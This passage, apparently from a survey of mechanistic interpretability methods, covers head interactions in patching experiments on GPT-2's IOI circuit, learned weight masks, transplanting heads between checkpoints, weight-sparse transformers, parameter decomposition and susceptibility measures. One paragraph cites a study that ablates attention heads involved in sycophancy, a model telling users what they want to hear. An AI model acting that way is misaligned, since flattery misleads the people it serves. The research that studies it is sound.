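For example, suppose $b = 2a$, with clean values $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. One hypothesis is that the logit difference is $a + b$. Another is that it is $a + b + (a-1)(b-2a)$. Patching A to 3 makes B recompute to 6, and both hypotheses predict 9. Patching B to 5 leaves A at 1, and both predict 6. They differ only when the experimenter sets A to 3 and B to 5 together, where the first predicts 8 and the second predicts 6. The four-point contrast for this change is 0 under the first hypothesis and 6 under the second.

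We can count such rivals among polynomials of degree three or less. With two components, these have ten independent terms: $1, a, b, a^2, ab, b^2, a^3, a^2b, ab^2, b^3$. On a single line, a cubic has four free coefficients. The two lines meet at the clean state, so together they fix $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ dimensions and leave three undetermined, spanned by $g$, $ag$ and $bg$. With $k$ components, there are $\binom{k+3}{3}$ terms, and the $k$ lines fix $3k+1$ dimensions.

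| Components | Terms | Fixed by single patches | Undetermined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 71.4% |

Joint patching on a full grid with four values per component would determine all of them. The shares count mathematical possibilities and don't measure how likely a network is to use one. They also depend on the connection from A to B being a straight line. If that connection passes through a normalisation step, the undetectable polynomials start at degree five. For the softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, there are no undetectable polynomials of any degree.

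### How visible the interaction is in real models

In a trained network, B's recomputed outputs scatter around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so single patches have some chance of detecting the interaction. To see how much, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on five tasks. Each run patched the outputs of two attention layers, alone and together, with activations from 32 other prompts. They reduced each output to its component along the direction that separates the two answer tokens.

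No cubic hypothesis was completely hidden from single patches in any run, but the term $g$ was much harder to detect with single patches than with joint ones. When $g$ was estimated from half of the recorded states and evaluated on the other half, its mean square was more than ten times larger over the jointly patched states than over the singly patched ones in 171 of the 185 runs. A random polynomial can also approach a ratio of ten by chance, but in 180 runs $g$ had a higher ratio than 95% of the 200 random polynomials drawn for that run. The ratio for the plain product $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$, which ignores how B depends on A, exceeded ten in 144 runs.

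This analysis uses the internal states, and uses the resulting logits only to exclude runs in which joint patching barely changed the output. It therefore shows how easily single patches could miss an interaction, but not that one exists. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts. Of the 38 groups of runs with the same model, task and prompt, 28 had a ratio above ten in every run.

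Comparing single and joint patching also requires moving activations over the same range in both. The single patches went beyond the two prompts' activations, in either direction, by up to half the distance between them, and polynomials can become large there. When the joint patches did not extend as far, joint patching seemed to test at least one hypothesis less well than single patching in 105 runs. Matching the ranges reduced this to nine runs.

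### Does a name mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues measured interactions directly by running the missing combinations on the IOI circuit. A was one of the four S-inhibition heads and B was one of the three name movers, which gives 12 pairs. They tested each pair on three prompts with 256 joint states, and 31 of the 36 pair-prompt combinations passed their checks.

The name mover's effect changed little. The root mean square of the contrast over a run's joint states had a median of 0.007 logits across runs, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual states deviated more. The largest contrast in a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect and was at most about 0.30 logits.

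The experiment fixes the name mover's output, however, so the S-inhibition heads can't act through its attention, which is their main route. The result shows that the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs almost additively, but the effects of patching each head separately might not add up, because the name mover would then recompute its output.

Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. They required the contrast to stay below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, in at least seven templates. All eight met both criteria, with medians between 0.007 and 0.018 logits and between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range. The criteria were not very strict. The team set them after seeing the first results, and the range had been about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range is roughly 6.5% of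 the typical effect.

A third criterion compared these pairs with controls, in which four heads from layers 0 to 3 with no known role in the task replaced the S-inhibition heads. The comparison was inconclusive because the plan required 90% of the contrasts in each group to be more than ten times the numerical noise of the computation. All 281 circuit contrasts met this threshold, but only 111 of the 268 control contrasts did. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are also much earlier in the network. Since the plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues still classify the whole result, which covers one connection in one small model, as exploratory.

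They also tried to predict the contrast from single patches with a cubic model. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. The two extra runs are therefore hard to replace, even when the contrast is close to zero.

### Larger interactions in the same circuit

Interactions are much larger when the other heads can recompute their outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the damage from patching two heads together with the sum of the damages from patching each separately, letting all downstream components recompute their outputs. They tested the 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that supply its information about the repeated name. In every pair the joint damage was less than the sum, by up to 0.50 logits, as expected when one head depends on the other, because patching either one already disrupts the path they share.

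The two negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads. With S-inhibition head 8.6 ablated, head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 0.62 instead of 1.25. Backup head 10.2 contributes 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers contribute the same amount whether or not the name movers are ablated, so they look like additional name movers rather than replacements.

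Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so a score for them measured in the intact model would have the wrong sign for the ablated one.

### When removing both costs less than the sum

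Several studies call a pair of components redundant if the joint damage is less than the sum of the separate damages. The redundant pair in the table shows the opposite pattern, with a joint damage of 3 and separate damages of zero. The direction depends on the experiment. When redundant components are restored to a damaged network, the joint recovery is less than the sum of the separate recoveries, but when they are removed from an intact network, the joint damage is more than the sum of the separate damages.

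*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For the pair it labels most redundant, the separate damages add up to 2.244, but the joint damage is 0.732. Ablating at least one of the heads alone must therefore do 1.12 or more in damage, so also ablating the other *improves* the score. That wouldn't happen if the heads were backups for each other. Their outputs are similar, but the ablation result suggests that one head depends on the other or is harmful without it.

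*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) extends the test to three components, in a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Ablating two learned features together had, on average, 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once (AND gates). The rarity of joint effects above the sum is evidence against backups but not against AND gates, because removing any one input already switches an AND gate off. Removing all three inputs of such a gate would therefore have only a third of the summed effect.

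The same components can also interact differently depending on the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablates ten heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The heads' joint effect was 96% of the sum of their individual effects for one kind of sycophancy, and 127% to 148% for two others.

Testing components in pairs can completely miss an interaction among three. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* with an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. The four-point contrast for two of the inputs is −2 when the third is held at 0 and +2 when it is held at 1. If the third input varies at random, the average contrast is zero for every pair, although the output depends on all three inputs. Instead of averaging, they record how much a component helps in every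 possible context, from the least favourable to the most favourable. Even for the ten IOI heads they tested, this takes 1,024 combinations.

### The cost of testing pairs

GPT-2 small has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. For each prompt, testing a pair requires a run with both components changed, and another run if the experimenter also clamps the downstream component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs even without the MLP layers.

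If part of the circuit is already known, most of these runs are unnecessary. Gong and colleagues found the IOI backup heads by measuring how much each head's effect changed after the name movers were removed. They prove that this change equals the sum of all the head's interactions with the removed heads, including interactions among three or more heads. Testing the 141 other heads against the three name movers this way takes two ablations per candidate. The sum doesn't show which of the removed heads a candidate interacts with, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

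If no part is known to start from, one can sample combinations at random. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off random sets of heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. They then fitted decision trees to the results to identify interactions. Interactions within a layer accounted for a larger share of the effect in the later layers. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so these interactions must arise in later computation. Removing heads chosen by this method preserved more accuracy than removing heads chosen by a purely additive model.

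The method assumes that when many components interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. Butler and colleagues confirmed this for words and image patches, but assumed it for attention heads. The three-input example above does not fit this pattern, and decision trees do poorly on such functions.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead learn which sets of heads are worth patching together. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives every head a score, samples sets that favour high-scoring heads, patches each set, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose patching does the most damage. It starts with large sets, which can expose backups, and gradually shrinks them to separate the members. It can also clamp some of the downstream heads to stop them compensating. In the IOI circuit, clamping reverses the ranking of the name movers and their backups.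 Patching each group without clamping gives 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. Averaging over clamped sets gives 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Across five tasks in each of three models, starting with large sets worked better than training on single heads, but it was only slightly more accurate than exact patching of each head. On a scale where 1 means that patching a few top-ranked heads does as much damage as patching all of them, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, and exact patching averaged 0.64. Clamping lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but reduced the damage from patching them. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models, because the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest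 task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The output is a ranking of heads, so finding which ones interact still requires patching the top heads jointly.

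## Masking, transplanting and decomposing weights

Unlike the activation changes in most of the experiments so far, a change to the weights acts on every text. It can also remove a fraction of a head or something that several heads share. To see how, write a weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one parts*, each the product of a column vector and a row vector:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

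Part $c$ measures how much of the input $x$ lies along $v_c$ and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. Deleting the part changes nothing on a text whose activations have no component along $v_c$. Researchers can stack the matrices of all the heads in a layer into one matrix, so a part can belong to several heads, each of which can contain many parts. Most matrices can be split in infinitely many ways, so researchers need a criterion for choosing a split.

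### Deleting weights with a learned mask

The simplest approach keeps the weights as they are and looks for the ones a task can do without. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, multiply every weight $\phi_i$ by a mask $Z_i$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice, so they make each mask random, with an adjustable parameter $\theta_i$:

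$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{U_i}{1-U_i} + \theta_i\Big)\right), \qquad Z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S_i - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The stretching and clipping make $Z_i$ exactly 0 whenever $S_i$ is below 1/12, and exactly 1 whenever it is above 11/12. The search then minimises the task's loss plus a penalty on the expected number of surviving weights:

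$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\, \phi * Z),\, y)\big] + \lambda \sum_i P(Z_i \neq 0)$$

The probability in the penalty equals $\sigma(\theta_i + \beta \ln 11)$, which changes smoothly with $\theta_i$, so gradient descent can lower it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same masks and rounds each one to 0 or 1 at the end.

The main objection is that choosing which weights to delete is itself a way of training a network. The loss rewards right answers even if the masked network reaches them differently from the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers split the weights of a small language model into rank-one parts and learned masks over them. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A mask trained to preserve this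 prediction kept only six parts and raised the probability to 0.895.

Bushnaq and colleagues then checked whether the parts outside these six were irrelevant. They used an adversary, a few steps of gradient ascent that set the strength of each remaining part between 0 and 1 to make "her" less likely. Four steps reduced its probability to less than 0.0005. A mask trained to withstand this adversary kept 150 parts, and the same test then left the probability at 0.443. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in any search that learns masks without an adversary, which would include masks over connections.

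Like the mask, though, the adversary can assemble a network that behaves unlike the original. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough adversary can make a valid circuit fail by exploiting random interference from unused parts, and they have no rule for how strong the adversary should be. So 150 is not the true size of the circuit either, but the small mask clearly left out much of what determines the prediction.

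Masks can also differ between searches. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022), which masks whole heads, repeats the pruning with four random seeds and keeps every head retained in at least one run.

### Moving a head's weights between checkpoints

Instead of optimising a mask, researchers can take replacement weights from the network's own training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with Pythia models, whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved during training). Early in training, these models get the IOI task wrong more often than chance. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name to the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

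To find what later corrects this, Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated each head at the final checkpoint and chose the one whose ablation lowered the logit difference most. In the 160M model this was head 8.9. At the final word, it puts 0.934 of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, it put only 0.009 there.

They then copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the final checkpoint into the same head at the early checkpoint. The early model ran normally, so the transplanted head operated on the activations of a much less trained network.

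| Model | Logit difference, early | After transplant | Final model | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

One head did far more than eight random ones, but the comparison is less demanding than it looks because the random set excluded the 20 heads that contribute most directly to the correct name, which were the most likely to help. In the 410M model, transplanting eight heads of this kind along with the suppressing head raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

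Two further experiments support the result. Inserting the mature head's *output* into the early 160M model raised the logit difference by 0.583, while inserting an output of similar size from another head raised it by 0.013. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the logit difference negative, at −0.535. Training therefore changed what the head computes, rather than just strengthening its output.

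A head's weights develop alongside the rest of the network. If the directions that carry names in the residual stream had shifted between the two checkpoints, even an essential head could have failed after the transplant. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter. A successful one shows that the head's weights can help the early network, but not that the final network depends on them. When Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated the suppressing head in the final models, the correct name still won on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, in order of model size, so they claim only that the transplanted weights are partly sufficient.

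Moving heads between separate training runs would be harder still, because different heads can end up with the same role. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, the main suppressing head was 10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other.

### Training a network with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that weight masks on ordinary networks give circuits too large to interpret directly. The OpenAI team instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights left nonzero fell gradually from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

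The models were trained on Python code. To extract circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over small components, such as individual neurons and single channels of a head, and set each deleted component to its average activation. Each nonzero weight in a circuit counts as one edge. At the same loss on the tasks, the circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as those from an ordinary, *dense* model that predicted code equally well.

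The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9.

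These circuits also come from learned masks, so the objection about training a new circuit applies here. Gao and colleagues tested them by deleting only the circuit's nodes from the full network, which severely damaged performance. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. This circuit decides whether a nested list needs two closing brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context and comparing the average with a threshold. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the test did not use the mask.

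*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

If the total number of parameters is fixed, making a model sparser, with fewer nonzero weights, gives it smaller circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Even so, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar capability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

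The circuits therefore belong to networks that nobody would use. To partly address this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, small maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the wrong mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of mark in a corresponding direction, but they don't show that it computes the answer with the same nine connections. The change may have activated a pathway that the dense model doesn't normally use.

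### Writing the weights as a sum of parts

*Parameter decomposition* works on the dense network itself. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it. They want each vector to be as simple as possible and as few as possible to be needed on any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needs a lot of memory because every vector is as large as the whole network. The researcher must also choose in advance how many vectors each input will need, and the method selects them using gradient estimates.

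Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size vectors with rank-one parts of single matrices. A small auxiliary network predicts each part's *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ on input $x$, between 0 and 1. During training, each part gets a random strength

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength. The training minimises

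$$\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[D(f(x; W_r),\, f(x; W))\big] + \beta_2 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

where $W_r = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top$ and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term makes the parts add up to the original weights. The second keeps the output the same however strong the unimportant parts are, and the third pushes the importances towards zero. (The full version sums over all matrices and adds a term that replaces one layer at a time.)

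They tested this on a toy network whose correct decomposition is known. The network compresses five inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them by computing $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. $W$ has one column per input, and the inputs are usually zero. If only the first input is active, $Wx$ is a multiple of the first column, and deleting the other columns hardly changes the output. The correct parts are therefore the five columns. Singular value decomposition could not find them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions. The stochastic method started with 20 parts and used five, which pointed in the same directions as the columns (cosine similarity 1.000) and had 99.3% of their length on average. The earlier method had shrunk them to about 90%.

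Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to a two-layer transformer trained to continue repeated sequences. They recovered the two steps of the induction circuit with one part in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix needed 11 parts, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy. The decomposed network's output was nearly identical to the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably.

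They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes and their sports. With so little data, most parts are unused, and the optimisation can write a new, smaller circuit into them, which is another form of the problem with learned masks. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that the new parts had to work with the original ones.

Parts can add up to the right weights, with only one needed for each text, and still contain no information about how the network works. For example, someone could invent a separate part for every training text, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that text, and add one last part that corrects the sum. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring the output to be preserved under any combination of strengths for the unimportant parts. Switching on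 the parts invented for other texts would disrupt the output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds the adversary from the princess example to the training and penalises parts that many inputs need.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied its decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and each position needed 205 of them on average. Many of the attention parts spanned several heads. When every part was weighted by its importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, which the original model had reached after about 9% of its training compute. The decomposition resists only weak adversaries. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the attack and 40 after 320. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement said the method would struggle to separate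 circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) think too many decompositions fit the weights and the final output. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each part of a matrix with a learned feature of the activations, and the part is on exactly when the feature is. The features must reconstruct the activations and the parts must reconstruct the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network.

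They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. A language model was given four texts that activate one part and a fifth that activates another, and had to pick the odd one out. For parts of Qwen, it chose correctly 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. With ASPD, removing the parts chosen for a particular feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times with VPD.

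These scores show that the parts are readable and useful for editing, but not that the network itself uses them. ASPD's objective doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand an adversary. Cao and colleagues left out such requirements after finding that they had mixed or negative effects on the scores.

The largest model they decomposed completely was GPT-2 small, with 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. Several parts match known steps of the IOI circuit. One in duplicate token head 3.0 and another in induction head 5.5 supply information to S-inhibition head 8.6. Deleting one query part and one key part from head 8.6 greatly weakened its attention to the second "John", so a small fraction of the head accounts for much of this behaviour. Other parts are less specific than the circuit. For example, one in head 5.5 responds to tokens that follow any name, while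 the circuit must pick out the token after "John".

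## Perturbing weights and data frequencies together

Deleting or replacing weights is a large, deliberate change. A newer family of methods instead makes many small random changes and records how the loss on thousands of tokens rises and falls. These methods aim to link components to *data patterns*, regularities in text that make one token follow a context, such as a repeated word pair or a closing bracket. Suppose an experimenter randomly nudges the weights of one attention head many times. If the nudges that raise the loss most on text in general raise it even more on closing brackets, the head probably helps to predict closing brackets.

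### Sampling weights near the trained ones

The nudges should leave the network working, so they have to be smaller in directions where a change does more harm. The *local posterior* is a probability distribution over weights with this property:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights, $w^*$ their trained values, and $L_n$ the average per-token loss on a sample of size $n$. The first term makes weights with a high loss improbable, and the second does the same for weights far from $w^*$. The constants $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strengths of the two terms.

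The name comes from Bayesian statistics. Per-token loss is minus the log of a probability, so with $\beta = 1$ the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the whole sample. Multiplying it by a prior distribution over weights gives a posterior, up to a constant. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which keeps the distribution local. A $\beta$ below 1 reduces the influence of the data.

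Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for millions of weights. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD) draws approximate samples from it by adding noise to something like ordinary training:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon)$$

The run, called a chain, starts at the trained weights. At each step, the gradient term moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss on a random batch of $m$ texts, the second term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise $\eta_t$ pushes every weight in a random direction. The weights keep moving around the trained values without settling, and go further in directions where the loss rises slowly. The experimenter records the losses along the way.

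### How tightly the loss constrains one head

The simplest use of these samples involves no change to the data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, froze all the weights of a transformer except those of one head, ran SGLD on that head, and measured how much the loss rose on average. (This is a different team from the one that traced the IOI circuit.) Their measure is

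$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

This is the *refined local learning coefficient*. If a single weight deviates from its trained value by $v$ and this raises the loss by $kv^2/2$, then, ignoring the pull of $\gamma$, the variance of $v$ under the local posterior is $1/(n\beta k)$. The loss therefore rises by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, and the coefficient is 1/2 however large $k$ is. A larger $k$ raises the loss more for a given deviation but also makes deviations smaller, and the two effects cancel. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing, and one that raises it by $kv^4$ contributes 1/4. For a whole head, the coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the loss constrains the weights, with directions where the loss is flatter than quadratic counting for less.

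It can also be read as an amount of information. With $d$ directions of the first kind, the region where the loss rises by less than $t$ has a volume proportional to $t^{d/2}$. Halving $t$ shrinks this volume by a factor of $2^{d/2}$, so specifying weights in the smaller region takes $d/2$ more bits.

Wang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and then diverged, with heads of the same type following similar curves. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more fixed phrases ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction.

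The coefficient can also be computed on a particular kind of text. The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had almost the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but 1.6 had a higher one on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1.6 had specialised in repetitions common in code. They ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. As predicted, the tokens for 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

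Wang and colleagues also used the coefficients to find a circuit. For simple text, they used the output of a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple phrases. On this text, the coefficients of several phrase-memorising heads in the first layer fell late in training, although ablation still linked these heads to phrases. They guessed that the heads were handling fewer simple phrases so that they could pass information to the second layer. Path patching supported this for head 1.5, which matches brackets. Disrupting what it received from the first-layer heads raised the loss on nested brackets, and this effect appeared at the expected stage of training. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

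Nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. The method also needs a new SGLD run for each kind of text, but adding a hypothetical change in the data lets researchers compare many kinds of text using the same samples.

### Mixing in a little of another kind of text

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider what would happen to a head if its training data had been slightly different. Let $q$ be the distribution of the training text and $q'$ another distribution, such as computer code or text that contains one particular pattern. The mixture is

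$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

With $h = 0.01$, for example, one percent of the text comes from $q'$. If $L$ is the average loss on $q$ and $L'$ the average loss on $q'$, the loss on the mixture is $L^h = (1-h)L + hL'$. It changes with $h$ at the rate $\Delta L = L' - L$.

Changing the loss also changes the local posterior. If code becomes more frequent, mistakes on code raise the average loss more, and the weights needed for code have less freedom to vary. To follow this in a single component $C$, Baker and colleagues split the weights into those of the component, $v$, and all the others, $u$. They define the *component observable*

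$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big]$$

The delta function $\delta$ restricts attention to cases where all the other weights have their trained values $u^*$. The observable is then the rise in loss on the *original* text when only the component's weights deviate. The *susceptibility* of the component is how fast the average of this quantity changes as $q'$ is mixed in:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\,\Big|_{h=0}$$

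The angle brackets stand for an average over the local posterior for the mixture $q_h$.

### Why no retraining is needed

Measuring this derivative directly would require SGLD runs on several mixtures, and a precise comparison of their averages. A short calculation makes these runs unnecessary. Write the prior as $\pi(w)$ and any observable as $\phi$. Before normalisation, the local posterior for the mixture has the density

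$$\rho_h(w) = \pi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}$$

The average of the observable is then

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi\,\rho_h\,dw}{Z_h}, \qquad Z_h = \int \rho_h\,dw$$

The mixture affects this average in two places.

1. In the numerator, differentiating the exponential in $\rho_h$ with respect to $h$ gives a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. This contributes $-n\beta\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$.
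2. In the normalising factor, differentiating $1/Z_h$ contributes $+n\beta\,\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$.

Adding the two and dividing by $n\beta$ gives

$$\chi = -\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\text{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

All these averages are over the local posterior at $h = 0$, so an experimenter can sample weights around the existing network using the original text, then evaluate the loss on any other text at those weights. The covariance of these losses gives the response to a change in the data, so the experimenter doesn't have to make that change.

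Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, trace this identity to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem in physics, which relates a material's response to a weak external force to its fluctuations when no force acts on it. They illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins divided into halves by a wall with one gap. Each spin points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Without applying any field, they measured the covariance of a spin in the left half with the total spin of each half. At moderate temperatures, its covariance with its own half was up to about 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which the whole grid aligns, correlations spread through the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. The covariances therefore revealed the wall clearly only over a certain range of temperatures. In a neural network, $n\beta$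 acts as the inverse temperature, so whether a structure is detectable may also depend on the value of $n\beta$.

### From datasets to single tokens

The distribution $q'$ can be as narrow as one token $y$ after one context $x$. Writing $\ell_{xy}$ for the per-token loss there, the *per-token susceptibility* is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\text{Cov}(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L)$$

Because covariances are additive, the susceptibility to any dataset is the average of the per-token values over tokens drawn from it. Baker and colleagues computed both the susceptibility and this average for the heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and found a correlation of 0.958.

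The per-token values can help explain a difference between datasets. Head 0.1's susceptibility to code was between −0.05 and −0.06, while head 0.0's was between 0.01 and 0.02. Much of each head's negative total came from the space token, which is common in code because programmers use spaces to lay out their programs. Its average per-token value was −1.89 for head 0.1 and −1.49 for head 0.0. This difference accounts for a little under a third of the gap between the two heads' negative totals.

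The values depend on the context as well as the token. In scientific papers, head 0.0 had mostly positive values on "to" as an ordinary English word and mostly negative values where the same token was part of a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Averaging over all occurrences of the token would have hidden this difference.

### A worked example with four heads

Suppose a network has four heads with one weight each, and let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the weights' deviations from their trained values. Half of the text follows pattern P and half follows pattern Q. Measured from their lowest values, the losses on the two patterns are

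$$\ell_P = \frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2}{2}, \qquad \ell_Q = \frac{v_3^2 + v_4^2}{2}$$

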